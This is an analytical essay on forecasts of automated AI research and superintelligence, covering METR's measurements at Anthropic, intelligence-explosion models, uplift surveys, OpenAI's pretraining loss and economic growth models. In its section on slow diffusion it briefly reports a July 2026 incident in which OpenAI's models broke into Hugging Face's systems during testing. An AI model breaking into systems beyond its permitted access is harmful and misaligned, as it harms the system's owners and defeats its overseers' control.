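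AI has also made progress on tasks that require judgement. METR rated the best evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and now rates those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Newer models may well produce evaluations that METR would use. But METR has only a few such tasks and scores them by expert opinion, so it has no doubling time for judgement and no horizon to put into the formula. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is not involved in METR's work, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

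METR's chart doesn't measure how well AI judges which research is worth doing, and this gap matters most for predictions of superintelligence. AI could reach a one-year horizon on checkable software tasks in 2028 and still have poor research judgement. Predicting the date of automated research from the chart assumes either that this judgement will improve at a similar pace, or that companies can rely on a few people for it while AI does everything else.

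## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Most forecasters who put superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 expect AI progress to speed up because they think AI will do more and more of the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. The current version of the argument divides the loop into steps, and there is now some evidence from inside AI companies about the early steps.

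*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running the experiments and analysing the results. According to the argument, AI takes over the coding first, so researchers can test their ideas sooner. It then learns to choose which experiments are worth running, a skill known in the field as research taste. An AI with both skills can do the whole research process, and a company can run as many copies of it as its computers allow, day and night. The copies produce a better AI, which then does the next round of research.

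The AI Futures Project's milestones follow the same order, from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, whose abilities extend well beyond AI research.

The coding step is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. There is less evidence about taste. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, but choosing between two existing ideas is a small part of a researcher's job.

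### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

AI that does research faster doesn't necessarily set off an explosion. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. A simple model weighs these two effects against each other. Let A be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be all the research done so far. Leaving out constants, the model is:

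A = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. Suppose AI now supplies all the research, so that the amount done each month is proportional to A. To double A, the total R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But A has also doubled in the meantime, so AI does that research twice as fast. Each doubling of A therefore takes

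2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, the effects cancel and the doubling time never changes. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until A is 32 times higher | Time until A is about 1,000 times higher | Sum of all doublings |
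|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 33 years | about 6,000 years | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.3 years | 18 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 40 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 16 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 13 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 9 months | 10 months | 10 months |

With r at 1.5, the doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must stop being true by then at the latest. Long before that, r would fall as software approached whatever limits it has. A company also has to train a new AI model, which takes time, before it benefits from most software improvements. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its own forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

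Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this definition of r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated r from how much past research effort had improved software efficiency, and concluded that it could well be above 1. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson let r start anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The extreme rows of the table reflect the ends of this range. The high end gives an explosion within a year, while the low end gives a process that practically stops. The published estimates of r therefore don't settle whether an explosion will happen, but they make it hard to dismiss one as impossible.

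Even if r is below 1, progress could be dramatic for a few years. Suppose that A doubled once a year before automation and that full automation cuts the doubling time to four months. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 26 months instead of 48, and progress becomes slower than it was before automation only after that. People could easily mistake this period for the start of an explosion.

### Whether computing power is the limit

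Researchers are the model's only input to research, but experiments also need computing power, which a company can expand only as fast as it can get chips and data centres. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the computers, the new researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose both matter equally, the computing power for experiments stays fixed, and labour grows tenfold. At an elasticity near zero, research output hardly changes. At 0.5 it rises 1.8-fold, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. At 1 it rises 3.2-fold, and at 2.6 it rises 4.6-fold.

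Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the elasticity is low, because ideas in AI are worth little until someone has tested them at scale. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, high enough for the loop to run on labour alone. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, the estimate fell to around zero. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on how much researchers can learn about a huge model by experimenting on small ones.

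Davidson responds to the bottleneck argument that better researchers waste less computing power, because they choose more informative experiments and abandon hopeless ones early. Better software also lets a company run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips. This seems right, but it doesn't help much if only a full-sized training run would settle a question.

### What METR found at Anthropic

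Until recently, the debate relied mostly on theory and old data. On 5 November 2026, METR published findings from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

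The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

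METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also did not find that a shortage of data or computing power was holding Anthropic back. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

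Readers can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

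The conclusion could still be right. METR had strong reason to protect its reputation, and Anthropic's confidential estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

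The evidence that AI caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence that it happened. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR says the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

After the report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in a comment thread started two years earlier, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index, the blogger points out, also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025.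 Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have reached the gains from reinforcement learning a year later.

This is a good objection, and it fits the smaller figure for the whole industry. METR partly accepts it, saying that things other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to what is keeping progress fast now. That distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure, so outsiders can't tell how well they address nostalgebraist's objection. From the public evidence alone, one can be fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up, but much less confident about why.

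### Why doubled progress is more than doubled productivity

It is easy to read METR's result as saying that AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as productive. It implies far more than that, for reasons that Cotra sets out. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Capabilities grow for two reasons. Companies use more computing power for training, and their researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same power. AI researchers speed up only the methods. If s is the share of past growth that came from better methods, and these now improve m times as fast while computing power grows as before, the overall pace is:

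(1 − s) + s × m

For this to equal 2, m must be 1 + 1/s. Methods must now improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. These figures match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Research also needs experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of research then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

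She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, the result also bears on the dispute over computing power. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and computing power equally important, extra labour can at most double the pace of research, but Cotra's central figures require a larger increase. So strong bottlenecks of the kind Erdil and Barnett describe either don't apply to Anthropic yet or apply less strictly than this simple formula suggests. They could still appear later, when AI has multiplied labour another tenfold. METR's finding that nothing was holding Anthropic back would be the best evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks,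 as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project released its current forecasting model in December 2025 and has moved its forecasts earlier at every update since. Early versions used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, and the model then simulated how automated coding would speed up the rest of research.

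| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new methods based on coding uplift and revenue |

In the spring, Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5. By August they distrusted extrapolating from time horizons, since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore introduced a method they prefer, based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift minus one is the gain from having AI, and they assume that this gain doubles at a steady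 rate until it is large enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

METR's report overtook these forecasts within three months. Lifland and colleagues estimated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. The figure can be reproduced from the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured. Attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI gives 1.72. If the contributions multiply rather than add, the result is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

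Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. METR's estimate also implied that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the group had estimated in August that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was surprised mainly by how many people were surprised.

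The group then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | the speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Levels of automation | Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks continue their trend | late 2027 |
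| Uplift per point of capability | each point on the Epoch index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | improvements in software alone are enough for an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | the real world resembles the model's runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is the most persuasive of these because it doesn't need the loop to get any stronger. It predicts the milestone in 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace. It gives two dates because allowing for uncertainty in the inputs changes the result slightly. The method still assumes that taste improves along with benchmark scores, but METR's tests of evaluation design and philosophical grading suggest that AI remains weakest at judgement.

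Davidson's model can't help to decide whether an explosion will happen, since it assumes one. It says only how fast one would be.

The earliest date comes from the filtered model and deserves the most suspicion. The group ran its existing model many times and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In most of these runs, AI already has the research taste of a typical human researcher, so they reach the milestone soon afterwards. But when an outcome occurs that had a 4% chance under the model, the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs may be a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because the pace in those runs was growing less steeply.

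METR's figure could also be too high. If the total acceleration is 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's plausible range, AI's part is only about 1.24-fold. Greenblatt had already expected roughly that much, so most of the case for changing the forecasts would disappear. If the total is threefold, the high end of the range, AI's part is about 2.5-fold and the new forecasts would be too cautious.

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If those figures are misleading, the methods that use them will all be wrong in the same direction. In a February entry in METR's *Notes*, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa got a very different answer with a much simpler model. He reduced the AI Futures approach to eight parameters and forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. His forecast predates the Anthropic data and uses a different milestone, so it doesn't rebut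 the others, but it shows how far forecasts built on the same idea can differ.

### How far to trust reports of uplift

Several of these forecasts use employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and there is good reason to doubt such estimates. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected to be faster, and even afterwards they believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

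AI has improved a lot since then, and when METR repeated the trial, it found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which it calls a likely lower bound (METR, 2026). Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, or withheld the tasks on which they most wanted to use it, because the trial might have made them work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI, and METR expects this problem to get worse as more developers refuse to work without it.

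In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity uplift of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it, and urges the company to explain the survey or stop publishing it. The rest of the title says that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines.

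This uncertainty greatly affects the uplift method's forecasts. With Kokotajlo's other two guesses unchanged, a present uplift of 4 moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from May 2028 to September 2027. An uplift of 1.2 moves it to May 2029, and an uplift of 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replies that the growth rate may be right even if the level is wrong. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and a steady tendency to exaggerate would not explain that rise. This is a fair point, although enthusiasm for a striking new model could also lead people to exaggerate more.

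Counting code avoids relying on opinion. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but the calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

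In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that its AI was *not* close to automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. METR believes it found this happening at Anthropic later that year. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

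### OpenAI's pretraining record

If AI is speeding up research across the industry, there should be signs of it outside Anthropic. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's previously private record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it learns to do before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same number. Loss is useful because it remains informative even after models get every question on a benchmark right.

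*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of data, would have suggested a slowdown.

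The sevenfold acceleration could have happened without AI speeding up its own development. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years before the break. Greg Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI had a stock of unused ideas and computing power, and a few larger training runs in quick succession would produce a steep drop. The slow years also make the later ones look faster by comparison. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who prefers a more exciting explanation should have to rule it out, and that METR should have discussed it.

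Loss is also only loosely related to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, while publishing the company's loss curve.

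The mismatch is now reversed, since OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend while the capability indexes have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not mean that the pace of capability gains has also changed sevenfold.

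Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of new pretraining methods as early as 2027, so the largest effect would be still to come. The next few models should help to show which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, its models' loss will fall more slowly once it has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. If AI is driving the improvement and r is above 1, the loss should keep falling at least as fast, and Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice its old rate.

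## How quickly superintelligence would change the world

The speed-up at Anthropic bears on only part of what people predict. Williams distinguishes three claims: automated AI research within a few years, superintelligence soon after it, and a transformed world soon after that. Each claim depends on the one before it and needs its own probability. Suppose a reader gives the first claim 70%, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 30% if both are true. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. Someone who hears "superintelligence by 2028" and pictures a world without jobs by 2030 has assumed the third claim, perhaps without noticing.

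Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed, and that the best sceptical arguments are against only the speed and scale. On the third claim, some people expect a century of technological progress in the decade after AI matches human researchers, while others expect the economic effects to take several decades or longer.

### Why the change could be fast

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and more efficient models do ten times as much work with the same computing power. People still do most of the world's research, so the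 growth in AI has little effect on the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort will grow at close to AI's rate.

Ten times as much research would bring less than ten times as much progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and discoveries tend to get harder. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They therefore think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. At that pace, the first Moon landing would have come less than four years after the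 first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

One of their replies about experiments is that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. That may be true of knowledge, but such a century would change most people's lives far less than the last one did. They argue more convincingly that AI could put an immense amount of planning into each experiment, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

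Standard models of economic growth also predict very fast growth if AI can replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain the mechanism. An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but not into more workers. As machines pile up, each new one adds less because there are too few people to work with it. If AI can do people's jobs, the economy can build workers as well, and the shortage disappears. Their basic model is:

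Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is all capital, including AI workers. The exponent β determines how much output rises when capital does. Part of the output pays for research, which raises A, and a second exponent measures how strongly technology responds to that research. Growth keeps accelerating if the two exponents add up to more than 1. Estimates for the US economy put the second exponent at about 0.32, so β would have to exceed about 0.68. With technology unchanged, doubling all the machines and AI workers would then have to raise output by more than about 60%.

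A second model assumes no technological progress but still gives growth above 30% a year if an AI worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves about a fifth of its income. The $15,000 figure comes from a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. At that rate the economy doubles in under three years. They gave about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth would happen by 2100. The models describe what follows once AI can do nearly every job, including physical ones, but do not predict when that will happen. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect robots eventually to build the factories that make more robots, expect this industrial expansion to start fairly gradually, because people would have to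 help build the first factories.

### Why it could take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. They consider AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as an AI code editor. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model may speed up invention without speeding up the rest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits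 on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them just by improving its own design.

A new AI capability may not have the effect people expect, as radiology shows. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn his prediction.

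Superintelligence could loosen some of these limits. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity partly because their owners had to work out how to reorganise them, and an AI better than any expert could do much of that work. But it could not give itself legal permission to practise medicine. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle to explosive growth, but think that preventing it would generally require lasting global coordination, which would be hard to sustain because of the rewards of using AI. This is a good argument about the world as a whole, but a single country can delay change within its own borders without help from others.

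Narayanan and Kapoor have weakened their claim about self-improving AI. In 2025 they wrote that their argument held even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. That is exactly the case that people who expect fast change have in mind. Narayanan still thinks that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

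The pair also wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, is a counterexample. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) gives a more general reason why harm might come before the benefits. He argues that large gains require improvements at almost every step of production, but damage to a single step can be very costly. Slow adoption therefore gives less protection against an attack on the financial system than against mass unemployment.

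### How one slow step holds back the rest

Suppose that developing a product takes 100 days. AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous but leaves a 10-day safety test unchanged. The product now takes 10 days, which is ten times as fast, and better AI can't improve on that unless it shortens the test. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times as fast that share becomes. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process is only 5.3 times as fast. If p stays at 90%, the overall speed-up approaches 10 as k grows.

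The formula also shows that a small enough bottleneck allows enormous change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking of AI's work as the final weak link and argues that even if AI does 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% prevents a singularity. But a process with only 1% of its original work left can still run a hundred times as fast.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, production needs every task, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If AI makes the tasks behind a share s of GDP infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP grows by a factor of:

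(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The symbol σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (half of what labour earns) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

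With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, AI that did all cognitive work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than a fifth. This calculation assumes that everyone else's work stays the same. Output would rise further if people who lost cognitive jobs moved to tasks that still needed people. The results also depend heavily on σ, as the bottom row shows.

The two economists simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The economists suggest that tasks such as running a kindergarten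 classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night might need people for decades.

These numbers come from a draft and have already changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% by 2040 as the fastest scenario in Jones's paper. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Coey argues that companies would direct their innovation at the bottlenecks, AI could improve AI, and investment could increase the supply of digital workers, but admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

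The objection about digital workers matters most, because it restores the assumption that makes growth explode in Erdil and Besiroglu's models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long essential tasks will still need people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and notes that the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. This is an example of weak links limiting growth, but it offers only limited guidance about superintelligence because those computers could not do most people's jobs.

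### The economy in 2026

AI's achievements in mathematics support the first two claims far more than the third. Williams notes that in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve another of the Millennium Prize problems. By October it had solved hundreds more important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But mathematics has very few of the bottlenecks described above, because a proof needs no laboratory, licence or customers, and a computer can check it.

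Even strong believers in fast progress accept that current AI is uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. He expects this to change because AI research has many measurable goals. He thinks AI that is good at this research could make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be much more broadly capable.

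Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful outside mathematics and AI research. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. That is very fast growth for such young companies, but the total equals only about 0.3% of US GDP. If revenue tripled every year, it would still be around 1% of today's GDP in mid-2027, but about 9% by mid-2029.

AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent rise in US productivity growth is probably due to factors that predate generative AI. They find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

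PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) is compatible with this finding, because a new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. Jason Furman, who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, likewise sees AI mainly as a source of demand. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports Furman's estimate that US labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period, or less than a tenth of a point a year.

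Furman also explains why a larger effect might come later. Perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it. Most have not used it on a large scale, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out what to do with it. But the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI appeared, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the growth.

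The evidence on AI's effect on employment is mixed. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects as small. Furman sees signs of disruption among young workers and in particular industries, but not across the labour market. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said large technology companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs after hiring too many people during and after the pandemic.

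Little of this evidence favours one view over the other. More proofs would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect a long delay between new capabilities and their effects. Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), Nathan Lambert describes AI as "a rounding error in everyday life", which fits either a slow transformation or the early part of a fast one.

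### Observations that would tell the views apart

Productivity growth outside the technology sector is the most useful economic measure to follow. Furman expects overall labour productivity to grow about 2.5% a year, not the 10% growth some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 0.7. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both predictions came from the same formula with different inputs. Several years of productivity growth above 4% across many industries would far exceed all these forecasts and resemble the start of Jones and Tonetti's fast path, which the US economy is not yet on.

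If the fast view is right, the delay between a capability and its widespread use should also shrink. Readers can pick a job that AI already does well in tests and see how long employers take to reorganise around it. If the delay stays at ten years while models improve every few months, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are real. For physical work, the sign of fast change would be robots starting to make more robots and factories with less and less human labour. A boom in data centres built by human crews would not show this.

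The share of income that goes to the owners of capital could eventually help show whether machines will take over every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that share approaches 100% if they do, but falls towards zero if some tasks permanently need people. On the model's slower path, however, the different futures look the same for about 75 years.

A decisive test of the prediction that superintelligence would quickly transform the world can begin only once superintelligence exists. If AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task arrives in 2028, but by 2032 economic growth is still below 5% and most people do much the same jobs as before, the prediction will have failed. Ordinary GDP growth in 2027 would be much weaker evidence against it, because AI would have had little time to spread.

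## Comparing the predictions with surveys, forecasters and markets

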